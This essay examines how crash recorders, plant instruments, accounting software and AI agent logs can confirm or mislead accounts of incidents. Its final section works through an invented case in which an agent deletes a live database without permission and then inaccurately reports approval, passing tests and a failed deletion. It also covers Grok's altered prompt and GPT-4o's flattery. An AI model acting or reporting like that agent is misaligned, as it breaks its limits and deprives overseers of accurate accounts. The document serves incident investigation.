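Most of the drivers in the Toyota investigation survived and could describe what had happened. Many of those who complained to NHTSA said that the car had surged forward from a standstill or at very low speed, and often that the brakes had not worked. Toyota had already recalled more than seven million vehicles because the accelerator pedal could stick or be trapped by a floor mat. Some people still suspected that a fault in the electronics could open the throttle.

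Crash evidence and testimony alone had often left such cases unresolved. In 2003 a driver in Santa Monica, California, drove through a farmers' market, killing 10 people and injuring 63. After a 13-month investigation, the NTSB concluded that he had pressed the accelerator when he meant to brake, and recommended recorders in all new cars. NHTSA could not read Toyota's recorders until early 2010, when the company supplied devices to read them that it still called prototypes.

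For its *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011), NHTSA inspected 58 vehicles between March and August 2010 and compared the recorder data with the damage, the scene and the drivers' accounts. Six vehicles had no usable data about the reported crash, and 12 of the incidents turned out not to involve unintended acceleration. In one of the remaining 40, a floor mat had trapped the accelerator. NHTSA judged that in the other 39 the driver had most likely pressed the wrong pedal, or both pedals at once.

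In 29 of those 39 cases (74%), the recorder showed no braking. In six more (15%), it showed braking only in the last second or so, too late to slow the car much. The accelerator reading was steady or increasing in 35 of the 39 cases, though not necessarily the same 35 in which braking was absent or late.

Outsiders disputed the prototype readers, so NHTSA drove test cars on a track and compared the recorded speed, accelerator position and brake-light signal with readings from independent instruments. NHTSA also read one recorder with each of its ten readers, and concluded that the pre-crash data were sound. An investigator can still misinterpret the data by forgetting, for example, that the brake reading shows only whether the brake-light switch was on, not how hard the driver pushed the pedal.

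The accelerator reading is not fully independent evidence of what the driver did, because these cars have no mechanical link between the pedal and the throttle. Sensors turn the pedal's position into an electrical signal, and a computer opens the throttle accordingly. A faulty signal might therefore make the engine race and also leave a record of a pressed pedal when the driver's foot was elsewhere. The same fault would not affect the brake-light switch. A reading of "no brake" is thus good evidence against a driver who claims to have braked, but it doesn't prove that the driver pressed the accelerator.

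NHTSA asked NASA engineers to examine the electronics. They confirmed that two faults together could in theory open the throttle, but only if both fell within narrow electrical limits and happened in the right order. Otherwise the car would normally detect the problem and switch to a safe mode. Detected faults should therefore be much more common than real runaways and show up in fault codes and warranty claims. NHTSA found no fault code related to throttle control in any of the 188 reported incidents it examined in Camrys with a newer type of pedal sensor. Neither agency found an electronic cause for the wide throttle openings drivers described.

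The one floor-mat case is a reason to read the 39 others carefully, because the recorder data correctly showed the accelerator's position but not what was holding it down. The recorder showed a high, unchanging accelerator reading with the brake on throughout. From those data alone, an investigator might conclude that the driver had pressed both pedals. The inspection showed that the driver had released the accelerator after overtaking another car, and the mat had held it down.

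How the cases were selected also matters. According to NHTSA (2011), in its separate account of the field inspections, staff favoured recent crashes in places they could easily reach, and they needed the owner's consent. About half the cases came from complaints to the agency, and the others came from police officers, the media and Toyota. The recorder stored data only if the car hit something hard enough, so even the hardest braking alone would not trigger it.

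That last condition affects the share of drivers who had not braked. If a fault made a car surge and the driver braked in time, there would be no crash and no recording. Such cases are quite possible, because NHTSA's tests found that working brakes could overcome even a fully open throttle. The sample would miss them and over-represent drivers who did not brake. The figure of nine in ten with late braking or none therefore applies to these crashes, not to all reports of unintended acceleration. This bias doesn't weaken the evidence about any one of the 39 drivers.

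The recorder data also did not cover older Camrys, because the model first received a recorder that stored pre-crash data in the 2007 model year, along with the newer pedal sensor. In the older type of sensor, NASA had found tin whiskers, tiny growths of metal that can cause short circuits. It linked this fault only to small throttle openings, which the driver could end by releasing the pedal, but NASA and NHTSA had to reach that conclusion from tests, complaints and warranty records.

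The drivers' accounts were often wrong about what their feet had done, but they were still needed because a recording of a car accelerating into a wall looks the same whether the driver meant to accelerate or brake. The circumstances also suggest that drivers pressed the wrong pedal. Of the 39 cases, 28 began at 15 miles an hour or less and 24 during parking, when drivers often have to brake. Thirty-one of the drivers were 55 or older. An electronic fault should not depend on the driver's age, although older people may be more likely to own these models.

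Complaints are not always independent of each other, and the people who file them were not always at the crash. NHTSA had received 75 complaints about fatal incidents since 2000, and 64 of them arrived after Toyota's floor-mat recall in October 2009. Some came years after the crash from relatives looking for an explanation. Fewer than a third of the 75 incidents involved a specific claim that the car had accelerated by itself. Complaints like these can justify checking a car, but a sudden rise in their number may reflect news coverage more than throttle faults.

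### Tempe: a driver, a phone and an automated car

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the system was in control, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. Investigators therefore had to check both the operator and the system.

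The operator told the NTSB that she had been monitoring the driving system's interface, a dashboard screen, and had not used either of her phones until she called for help after the crash. Watching that screen was part of her job, so it gave her an innocent explanation if she had looked down, and nobody outside the car could have refuted it.

An inward-facing camera made it possible to check the operator's account that she had been looking at a screen on the dashboard before an experimental autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quoted the NTSB's finding that she had looked away from the road for an extended period, towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Someone reading a dashboard screen would not have been looking there. The camera didn't show what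 was on her phone, so the video alone could not establish what she was looking at.

The police obtained records from the streaming service Hulu, which showed a television programme playing on her account until 9:59 p.m. These records are also inconclusive by themselves, because she could have been listening without watching, and times given to the minute can't show where she was looking in the final seconds. The video shows the direction of her gaze, and the streaming records show what she could have been watching. Together they are strong evidence against her statement, and Fortune (2019) reported without qualification that she had been watching a video.

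The streaming records were especially valuable because neither the operator nor Uber kept them. For AI agents, this kind of record is called a receiving-side record. The camera footage and the driving system's log recorded different things and would not normally share an error, but Uber's equipment produced both, so an investigator who distrusted the company would not count them as wholly independent.

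The driving system's log considerably changed the account of the crash. The system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until impact, but it never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. According to *Blind Spot*, a summary in an AI newsletter, the software restarted its tracking each time it changed its classification, so it did not register that she was moving into the car's path. About 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around an object it treated as stationary. Moments later it identified a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped the plan.

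The car began to slow down gently. It warned the operator about 0.2 seconds before the impact, when it was travelling at up to 40 miles an hour and was at most 12 feet from the point of collision. That was too late for anyone waiting for the alarm to prevent the collision, so the operator could have helped only by watching the road herself.

The crash would look like the fault of one distracted person to an investigator who had only the operator's statement, the video and the streaming records. An investigator who had only the log would see what looks like a software failure and would not know that the operator had also failed as a safeguard. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

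The log also held more than the working rule would suggest. Investigators usually depend on testimony to find out what a driver took an object to be, but Uber's system had stored its classifications, so investigators could read them directly. The log did not show why the car failed to brake hard. *Blind Spot* attributes this to a decision by Uber's developers to disable the system's emergency steering and braking because these behaved erratically. To learn the reason for a decision like that, investigators have to ask the people who made it or find their documents. This is also true of Uber's decision, less than five months before the crash, to put one operator in each test car instead of two.

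Fortune reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The crash log cannot confirm this claim either, because it does not show what different software would have done. To check it, someone independent of Uber would have to run the revised software on the sensor data from that night.

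## When has the record been wrong or incomplete?

NHTSA tested Toyota's recorders thoroughly before relying on them over the drivers' accounts. Without such tests, people can easily assume that the machine is right whenever it contradicts a person. In the five cases below, the record was wrong or missing, or people took it to mean more than it did. All five happened without anyone falsifying a record, which is a separate danger.

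### Three Mile Island: a light that showed only the command

Early on 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the pumps supplying water to one reactor's steam generators stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened, as designed, to let out some of the coolant. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and coolant escaped for more than two hours while the operators believed the valve was shut.

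In 1979, operators at Three Mile Island thought a stuck-open relief valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out. The President's Commission on the accident found that the light going out showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The plant had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier, so it was meant to reveal this fault.

Once the system had sent the signal, the light would go out whether or not the valve closed, so the unlit light was no evidence either way about the valve's position. An operator who later swore that the panel had shown a closed valve would have been sincere, and a log of the light would have matched his statement. Someone reading an AI agent's transcript can make the same mistake if the transcript shows a tool call but not what the call achieved.

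Other instruments did respond to the valve itself. Escaping coolant heated the drain pipe, and one of the plant's emergency procedures listed 200°F in that pipe as a sign of an open valve. The heat could have shown the operators that the light was misleading, but they discounted it because the pipe often ran hot from a small leak. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered readings of around 230°F, but the recorded temperature reached 285°F.

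The plant's computer also printed alarms, but so many came in that the printer fell more than two and a half hours behind. At one point it jammed and lost information. A late printout can still help an investigator if each line gives the time of the alarm. But if the computer registered an alarm at five o'clock and printed it after seven, the investigator can't assume that anyone in the control room had read it at five.

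### Texas City: a falling level in a filling tower

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a tower, about 170 feet tall, that heated liquid hydrocarbons to separate them. They pumped liquid in for about three hours with the bottom outlet shut. Liquid overflowed into a drum meant for emergency releases. It then burst out of the drum's stack like a geyser, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's digest of the case, CSB (2025). The explosions killed 15 people and injured 180 (the board's full report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire*, 2007).

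Shortly before the release, the level reading in the control room was below ten feet and drifting down. The true level was about 158 feet. The instrument covered only the bottom nine feet or so of the tower, and it measured the level indirectly, from how strongly the liquid buoyed up a submerged cylinder. Such an instrument works roughly like this:

reading = share of the cylinder under liquid × (actual density ÷ density assumed at calibration)

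Once liquid covers the whole cylinder, the reading depends only on the liquid's density, which falls as the liquid heats up. Suppose heating lowers the density from 0.68 to 0.56 in an instrument calibrated for 0.70. The reading falls from 97% to 80%, however much liquid collects above the cylinder.

A reading stuck at its maximum might have made someone suspicious, but a slowly changing one looks like the output of a working instrument. Comparing an operator's testimony with the log would not expose the error either. If he said that the level had been normal and falling, his statement would match the log, because both came from the same instrument.

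Calculating the change in level from the flows could have exposed the error. The depth gained is the inflow minus the outflow, multiplied by the time and divided by the tower's cross-section. In a tower with a cross-section of 120 square feet, an inflow of 4,800 cubic feet an hour with the outlet shut raises the level by 40 feet an hour. The control system at Texas City displayed the flows in and out on different screens and did not do this calculation for the operators. A separate high-level alarm also failed to sound, and the glass for viewing the level directly was too dirty to read.

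### Horizon: a loss that existed only in the software

The Post Office introduced the Horizon accounting system in its British branches from 1999. Subpostmasters, who ran the branches, entered each transaction at the counter, and Horizon calculated how much cash they should have. If they had less, Horizon showed a shortfall.

Suppose a branch starts the day with £10,000, takes in £3,000 and pays out £2,000. It should have £11,000, and it does. If the software mistakenly counts a £500 deposit twice, it calculates that the branch should have £11,500 and shows a £500 shortfall. The cash count, the only physical measurement, is correct. The error is in the figure the software compares it with.

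The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters and employees for theft and fraud, using such shortfalls as evidence. It relied on a legal presumption that computers work correctly, as Bentham's Gaze explains in *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*. Courts sent some of the accused to prison. A group of subpostmasters sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser concluded that errors in Horizon could have caused apparent shortfalls. In 2024, Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of convictions.

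Until 2000, anyone in England and Wales who wanted to use a statement from a computer-produced document as evidence had to prove that the computer was operating properly and that nobody had misused it. After Parliament repealed that requirement, courts presumed that a computer had been working correctly unless evidence showed otherwise. A practical argument for this is that few trials could afford an expert witness for every till receipt and phone bill.

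According to *The presumption that computers are reliable*, in the barristers' magazine Counsel, the threshold for challenging the presumption is low, and after a successful challenge a prosecutor must prove the evidence reliable to the criminal standard. But a subpostmaster first needed some sign of a malfunction, and the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the records of Horizon's known errors. Most of the accused could offer little beyond their own denial, which the disputed data seemed to refute.

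The lawyer Stephen Mason traces the problem to the Law Commission, which advises on law reform and recommended the repeal. His submission to the government, *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), argues that the Commission wrongly based its recommendation on simple breath-alcohol testers. A technician can check a breath tester against a sample of known strength, but no single test can do the same for software that combines entries from thousands of counters.

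Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice sought views on the presumption between January and April 2025 in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Ministers had probably not published a response by the time that government left office in 2026, because the government's website still labelled the document a "closed call for evidence" afterwards, and that label normally changes when a response is published. Reformers were still challenging the presumption in December 2025, when *A framework to update the Common Law presumption* (Thimbleby, 2025) argued for regulating both digital technology and its developers.

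### Washington: five figures for one altitude

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter's route had a ceiling of 200 feet at that point, so people immediately wanted to know how high it had been. Three days later, as Carrier Management reported, investigators released altitudes for the two aircraft that differed by more than 100 feet. Since the aircraft had collided, at least one of the figures had to be wrong.

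| Source | Aircraft | Altitude at or near the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Flight recorder, early figure | Jet | 325 feet, plus or minus 25 |
| Control tower data, early figure | Helicopter | 200 feet |
| Control tower display, revised figure | Helicopter | 300 feet, rounded |
| Flight recorder, radio altitude | Helicopter | 278 feet |
| Flight recorder, corrected pressure altitude | Helicopter | About 100 feet below the other recorded altitudes |

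The investigators had disagreed about releasing the first figures. NTSB member Todd Inman warned that tower data can be imprecise, according to The Washington Times (2025). The NTSB published the revised tower figure on 4 February. FLYING explained that the display rounds to the nearest hundred feet, so a reading of 300 could represent any altitude from 251 to 350 feet.

The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), put the collision at 278 feet, below the range first given for the jet. The figure comes from the helicopter's radio altimeter, which measures height by timing radio waves that bounce off the surface below. At impact, its reading was within 10 feet of the reading from the jet's radio altimeter. The investigators also estimated the jet's altitude from air pressure and satellite positioning, and these estimates were generally within 20 feet of its radio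 altimeter reading.

The helicopter's recorder also stored an altitude derived from air pressure. Its documentation called this "barometric altitude", which includes a correction for the local weather, but the recorder had stored the uncorrected value. Even after the investigators corrected it, it was about 100 feet too low. They could check this without using another instrument because the helicopter had taken off and landed that evening at places of known elevation, where the corrected value was also 80 to 100 feet too low.

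The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* had declared these pressure data invalid, but the final report used them. In tests, pilots flying three similar helicopters wore chest cameras that filmed the altimeters on the right side of the cockpit, where the instructor had sat on the accident flight. The recorded pressure altitude, once corrected, matched what the barometric altimeter on that side displayed. The data were wrong about the helicopter's height, but they probably matched what the instructor's altimeter had shown him. The NTSB concluded that the crew had likely seen a reading about 100 feet too low and thought they were below the ceiling.

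The NTSB found that an altimeter system could meet its specifications and still be this far out, although *Fatal Discrepancy* (Brotak, 2026) calls the altimeter faulty. For the test flights, the Army estimated an instrument error of 20 to 45 feet, an error of 50 feet from the airflow around a helicopter with mountings for external tanks, and a temperature error of 36 feet. These add up to 106 to 131 feet. Without the mountings, the airflow error is 7 feet and the total is 63 to 88 feet.

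The temperature effect is specific to a warm test day, so the totals don't apply directly to a January night. The crash damaged the helicopter's own barometric altimeters too badly for a working test, so the NTSB wrote only that the crew "likely" saw a low reading. Pilots and mechanics make the usual checks with the rotor stopped, so those checks would have missed the part of the error caused by air that the rotor pushes down.

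About four minutes before the collision, the pilot gave the altitude as 300 feet and the instructor gave it as 400, and neither remarked on the difference. The difference may not have seemed odd to them. Newsday reported that an Army pilot testified she would not be alarmed by a gap of 80 to 100 feet between altimeters, because at low altitude she relied more on the radar altimeter (also called the radio altimeter).

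The instructor's barometric altimeter also supplied the altitude that the helicopter's transponder sent to air traffic control, in steps of 100 feet. The tower's early figure of 200 feet may therefore have contained the same error as the altimeter, in which case it was not an independent check. This would not explain the later figure of 300 feet, which AVweb's *NTSB Update Cites New Altitude Information* attributes to a regional control centre that combines several radar and other sources.

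The sound recordings differed as well. Seventeen seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet. The helicopter's voice recorder shows that one of its pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind". An investigator with only the tower's recording would conclude that the crew had received the instruction and ignored it. Like the light at Three Mile Island, the tower's recording reliably showed what was sent but not what happened at the other end.

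The helicopter's recorder had no clock, so the NTSB timed its data by matching the moment of impact to the same moment in the jet's recorder data. The helicopter's recorder should also have stored each press of the transmit switch, which investigators use to align flight data with cockpit sound, but those data were missing.

### Jeju Air: four minutes without a recording

On 29 December 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737 landed at Muan in South Korea with its wheels up and hit a concrete structure, killing 179 people. ABC News' *Black boxes from South Korea plane crash* reported that both recorders had stopped about four minutes before the crash. The Korea Times (2025) reported that the voice recorder last saved data at 8:58:49, moments before the captain declared an emergency. The aircraft was then at 498 feet and about 1.1 nautical miles from the runway. The preliminary report did not explain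 why the recorders stopped, according to SBS News' *Duck DNA reportedly found in engine of Jeju Air plane after crash*.

Both recorders stopped at the same moment, so a shared cause is far more likely than two independent failures. If each recorder failed independently on one flight in a thousand, both would fail on the same flight only once in a million, and hardly ever at the same moment. AVweb's *Last Four Minutes Of CVR, FDR Data Missing From Jeju Crash* reported that the aircraft also stopped broadcasting its position at that time, which supports the theory that it had lost all electrical power. Having two recorders did not protect against a loss of power. Some newer aircraft have a reserve supply that keeps the voice recorder running for about ten minutes, which would have covered the missing four minutes.

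The recorders are not evidence for or against any claim about what the pilots did in those four minutes, because they would be blank whether or not the claim was true. For that period, investigators need sources outside the aircraft or traces in the wreckage. They know about the emergency call, for example, only because someone on the ground received it.

A failed download can also leave a gap in the data. Korean investigators found on 4 January that the voice recording had stopped early, but announced it only after the NTSB had checked the result. In Washington, investigators released altitudes within three days and revised one of them three days later.

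### Testing a record before relying on it

It helps to start with what the equipment measured or calculated. The light at Three Mile Island responded to an electrical signal, the instrument at Texas City responded to buoyancy, and a Horizon shortfall was the result of a calculation. The investigator can then ask whether the entry would have looked different if the claim it is used to support were false.

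For each time in the record, the investigator needs to know which clock produced it and what event it marks. The time given for an alarm could be when the sensor reacted, when the computer registered it or when a person could first read it. If a recorder has no clock, like the helicopter's, investigators have to get the times by matching its data to another source, and any error in the match carries over into those times.

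Processing can introduce errors after a sound measurement. In Washington, the tower display rounded the altitude and the recorder's documentation mislabelled it. At Texas City, the level reading depended on a density set in advance. Horizon's balances depended on software that the accused could not inspect. An investigator who has the unprocessed values and the conversion rules can repeat the processing.

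A second source is valuable only if it could have shown the error. The drain-pipe temperature could reveal an error in the valve reading, and the ground at a heliport could reveal one in the altimeter reading. An operator's memory of a gauge can't reveal the gauge's error, and neither can a record that shares its sensor or software.

### Are such failures too rare to matter?

The crash recorder cases are probably famous because they are unusual, and crash recorders are probably far more reliable than people in most cases. In Washington, most of the altitude data were sound, and investigators found the bad data by comparing them with other recorded data, without help from any witness.

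Evidence on how often recorders fail is limited. Six of the 58 Toyotas that NHTSA inspected, about 10%, had no usable data on the reported crash, but that figure counts missing data rather than wrong data. All three helicopters in the NTSB's camera tests had altimeters that read low, and the Army found wrong transponder settings on several other helicopters. These samples are small, and investigators chose them because something had already gone wrong. But they show that an error can be rare across all equipment and still affect most units of one type.

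A system with a low error rate can also be wrong in a large share of disputed cases. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and the software creates a false shortfall once in every 10,000 balances. That produces 12 false shortfalls a year out of 120,000 balances. Accounts that balance never reach a prosecutor, so if theft causes another 12 shortfalls, half of the shortfalls the prosecutor sees are false, even though the software works correctly 99.99% of the time.

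Routine checks, made when no one is disputing the data, would give a better estimate of how often recorders are wrong. The FAA recommends that operators of aircraft with digital flight recorders check at least every 18 months that the recorded data are reasonable. The Army had no such routine check for the helicopter's recorder after installing it, and the NTSB has recommended that it introduce one.

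## Which records of a deployed AI system can confirm or refute its account?

The records of an AI agent's run are usually split among several organisations. In the invented deletion case, the company runs the harness, a model provider runs the model on its own servers, and a cloud firm hosts the database. The user may also have a copy of the conversation. To test the agent's account of what it did, an investigator has to know which record could contradict each claim and whom to ask for it. The table lists examples of claims that an agent, or the company using it, might make.

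| Record | A claim it can test | What it leaves open | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full assembled input | "Nobody told me about the ban" | Whether the text influenced the model | Whoever runs the harness; the model provider receives it too |
| System prompt | "My instructions allowed it" | Whether the copy on file is the one the model received | The developer or deploying company |
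| User messages | "The user approved it" | What the user meant | The deploying company and the user |
| Retrieved documents and memory | "The manual recommended it" | Whether the document was right | The deploying company; the document's publisher |
| Model version | "It only began after the update" | Which part of the update was responsible | The model provider |
| Sampling settings | "It ran at temperature zero" | Whether the servers applied the setting correctly | Whoever sent the request; the provider, for default values |
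| Tool calls | "I ran the tests" | Whether the outside program did what the call requested | Whoever runs the harness |
| Tool outputs | "The tests passed" | Whether the outside program reported correctly | Whoever runs the harness; sometimes the tool's operator |
| Harness logs | "The system blocked my request" | What happened outside the harness | The deploying company or the agent's maker |
| Receiving-side records | "The deletion failed" | Why the agent requested it | The operator of the database, mail server or other service |

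### What the model received

For each call to the model, the harness assembles an input that can include memory from earlier sessions, documents, and instruction files from the user's machine as well as the conversation. It can also leave out older text to save space. An agent's claim that nobody told it about a ban on deletions could therefore be accurate for the step at which the model wrote the deletion call, even if the ban appears at the top of the transcript. To check, the investigator needs the model's input for that step.

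*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) presents TRACE, a research framework that keeps this record. Before every model call, TRACE stores the complete assembled context and the serialized request, which is the exact message the harness sends to the provider. The two can differ because software converts the context into the provider's format before sending it. TRACE also logs every tool call, every change to the files in the agent's workspace, and how each piece of memory got into the input.

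A record of the exact request would have helped explain why the agent published Dwyer's draft article and insisted that he had told it to. If the request labelled the model's own sentence as the user's, the error came from the harness. If the label was correct, the error arose later, either in the model or on the provider's servers, which convert the request into tokens. Only the provider can log that conversion.

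Hagar also used TRACE to measure how much a hidden line of memory can affect which sources a model cites. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, and each question always came with the same ten search results. In some trials the harness inserted one sentence before the question, such as a note that the user liked to read a particular publisher. In an ordinary chat window, the user would not see this sentence. When the sentence named a publisher, the chance that the publisher was among the first three sources cited rose by 33 to 39 percentage points. A sentence about the user's houseplant made no detectable difference.

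Experiments like this can help show that a piece of text influenced an answer. When the note named a right-leaning publisher, the model GPT-6 Luna cited that publisher among its first three sources in 58% of answers, compared with 8% without a note. Of every 58 answers that cited the publisher when the note was present, at most 8 would have cited it anyway, so the note made the difference in at least 50, or 86%. If the model told a user it chose the source purely for its relevance, that account would probably be wrong. But an investigator would also need the memory record to know that the note was in that user's input. TRACE does not reproduce any commercial product, so the percentages may not apply to one.

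Investigators need a stored copy of any document the agent retrieved, because a web page can change after the agent has read it. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports link to archived versions of a tool's public documentation from the time of the incident. An investigator can use such a copy to check whether the agent quoted a manual accurately, but not whether the manual was correct.

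### Grok's changed system prompt

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt. According to its statement, as printed by IT-Online, the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The Decoder (2025) reported that someone had made the change in the early hours of 14 May.

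A user's copy of the conversation would have contained an ordinary question and an off-topic answer. A reader with only that copy might have blamed the model's training or something it had found on the internet. Only someone with the system prompt could see the instruction.

Grok's own explanation was that its system prompt had told it to accept the "white genocide" story as real and reflect this even in unrelated answers. This may have been a paraphrase of its instructions, but a language model can also produce a plausible explanation from whatever else is in its input, including other people's speculation. xAI's statement confirms that a prompt change caused the replies but does not give the wording, so it cannot confirm the details of Grok's explanation. A log of the full input assembled for the model could confirm those details.

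xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Outsiders can now read the wording and see when it changes, but they can't tell whether xAI's servers were using the published version at a given moment. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quoted the company as saying that the person who changed the prompt had got around its code review. Someone able to do that might also change the live prompt without changing the public copy.

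The Decoder also reported that Grok had questioned the accepted death toll of the Holocaust, and that xAI had not clarified whether the changed prompt was responsible. If xAI kept a log that pairs each reply with the system prompt in use at the time, it could quickly check whether Grok wrote this reply under the changed prompt. If Grok wrote it under a different prompt, the change was not the cause. Otherwise, xAI would still need to find out whether Grok gave such answers without the change.

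### Faults between the request and the reply

The model's version can matter as much as its instructions. Ezell and colleagues cite OpenAI's 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter its users. A version record can show whether a flattering reply came before or after the update, but not which part of the update was responsible. Even OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together caused the flattery.

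TRACE records both the model name the harness requested and the name the provider reported, because a name may not always refer to the same model. If the names differ, the investigator knows to ask the provider what ran, but even when they match, the provider may still have changed the servers or the software that runs the model.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults, which made its Claude models give worse answers in August and early September 2025. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The fault misrouted about 0.8% of that model's requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers.

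The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third was in the software that quickly picks out the most likely next tokens. It sometimes returned completely wrong results and could leave out the most likely token.

The third fault could lead a model to name the wrong database to delete. For example, the model might give "staging" (a test copy) a probability of 90%, "production" 6% and "backup" 4%. If the software loses "staging", it picks between the other two in proportion to their probabilities, so "production" comes out 60% of the time. The transcript would contain only the word "production". An investigator would naturally read it as the model's choice, and so might the agent if asked to explain it.

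The logged sampling settings could make this mistake more convincing. At temperature zero, the software should always choose the most likely token, so an investigator who found that setting in the log would conclude that "production" had been the model's first choice. But in December 2024, Anthropic discovered that some of its servers occasionally dropped the most likely token at this setting. It added a workaround, and removing it in August 2025 exposed the third fault.

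The first fault could also affect an agent's explanation of its own failure, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. If a user asked in the same session what had gone wrong, the misconfigured server would probably have produced the answer.

An investigator looking for such faults needs to know which server handled each request, what software it was running and when that software last changed. Anthropic controlled the servers and software and still took weeks to find the faults. Its routine tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and its privacy controls limited engineers' access to users' conversations. The third fault appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but undid the change there as a precaution.

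A company could also use a serving fault as an excuse. When fewer than one request in a hundred goes to the wrong server, misrouting is an unlikely explanation for any particular failure, unless the provider's records show that the request was misrouted.

### The deletion case, claim by claim

Suppose that the agent's report on the deleted database contains four claims. It ran the tests before deleting anything, the tests passed, the user approved the deletion, and the deletion then failed because the database did not respond. The last claim implies that something else destroyed the data. The harness and the database server have these entries, all invented:

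| Time | Kept by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:05 | Harness | System prompt forbids changes to live data without the user's permission |
| 14:00:05 | Harness | User asks for a clean-up of unused resources |
| 14:03:40 | Harness | Tool call: run the tests |
| 14:04:02 | Harness | Tool output: 212 passed, 38 skipped (no database connection) |
| 14:06:15 | Harness | Model asks whether it may rename some old files |
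| 14:06:50 | Harness | User answers "go ahead" |
| 14:07:30 | Harness | Tool call: delete database *customers* |
| 14:07:31 | Database | Delete command for *customers* received from account *agent-7* |
| 14:08:00 | Harness | Tool output: no response within 30 seconds |
| 14:08:53 | Database | *customers* deleted |

The harness log supports the claim that the tests ran before the deletion. It shows the call to run the tests, a detailed output 22 seconds later, and no deletion call until more than three minutes after that. If the investigator had reason to distrust the harness, a log from the machine that ran the tests would be a better check.

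The agent's claim that the tests passed is true of the 212 that ran. The test program skipped the other 38, which needed a database connection and so were probably the most important to run before a deletion. A manager who read only the agent's report would not know that any tests had been skipped.

The log contradicts the claim of approval. The user did write "go ahead", but in answer to a question about renaming files, and no other message gives permission to delete anything. The investigator can ask whether the user gave permission in an earlier session or in a conversation with a colleague, and can check the assembled input for any trace of it. If the input contained no permission, the agent had no approval to act on, even if the user had told other people that the deletion was fine.

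The harness log doesn't show whether the deletion failed, because it contains only a request and no response. The command might never have arrived, the database might have rejected it, or the deletion might have taken longer than the harness waited. The database's own record shows that the command arrived within a second and that the deletion finished 53 seconds after the harness stopped waiting. The tool output was accurate, but the agent wrongly concluded from it that the deletion had failed. Since nothing in the agent's input showed that the deletion had gone through, its false statement is not evidence that it was trying to deceive anyone.

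The opposite error can occur because some services confirm a request as soon as they queue it, and may then fail to carry it out. An agent could honestly report a deletion that never happened, and its transcript would contain a confirmation.

The database record identifies an account, which engineers at the company might also use. An engineer could have sent a delete command just as the agent's command got lost, but this would be a remarkable coincidence. The timing argument also assumes that the two clocks agree. The investigator can check this with other commands that appear in both logs, much as air accident specialists use radio transmissions. If the harness attached an identifier to each tool call and the database stored it, the investigator could match the entries without relying on the clocks.

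Even the entry "deleted" is only a message from the database software, so the direct check is to look for the data. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep details of a tool's state before, during and after an agent uses it. In this case, those details would show that the customer records existed at 14:07 and were gone by 14:09. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) make a similar point about testing agents before release. Their paper, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, lists changed database entries among the side effects that are hard to check, and cites newer benchmarks that examine the state in which an agent leaves a system as well as its final answer.

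### From events to causes

Once the company knows that its agent deleted the database, it will want to know what to fix. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of such incidents into three groups and link each group to records that can help identify it. *System factors* are design choices that stay the same from one use to the next. *Contextual factors* are the particular task, tools and information. *Cognitive errors* are visible failures to observe, understand, decide or act properly. All three can contribute to one accident, as they may have done here:

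| Type of cause | Possible example in the deletion case | Records to look at first |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | The harness passed on delete commands without asking the user to confirm | System prompt, harness logs, design documents, change logs |
| Contextual factor | The request for a clean-up was vague, and the agent's account could delete live data | User messages, retrieved information, details of the tools |
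| Cognitive error | The model treated "go ahead" as permission to delete | The model's outputs and actions, and its chain of thought |

Ezell and colleagues consider the model's outputs, its chain of thought and timestamps useful for all three groups. They list the random seed, model version and temperature mainly as information for reconstructing an incident.

The framework is a good guide to where to look, but investigators shouldn't apply its mapping too strictly. The mapping links user messages only to contextual factors, yet investigators would need to read the user's message and the question before it to show that the model had misunderstood "go ahead". The evidence for a cognitive error is often a mismatch between the model's input and its output.

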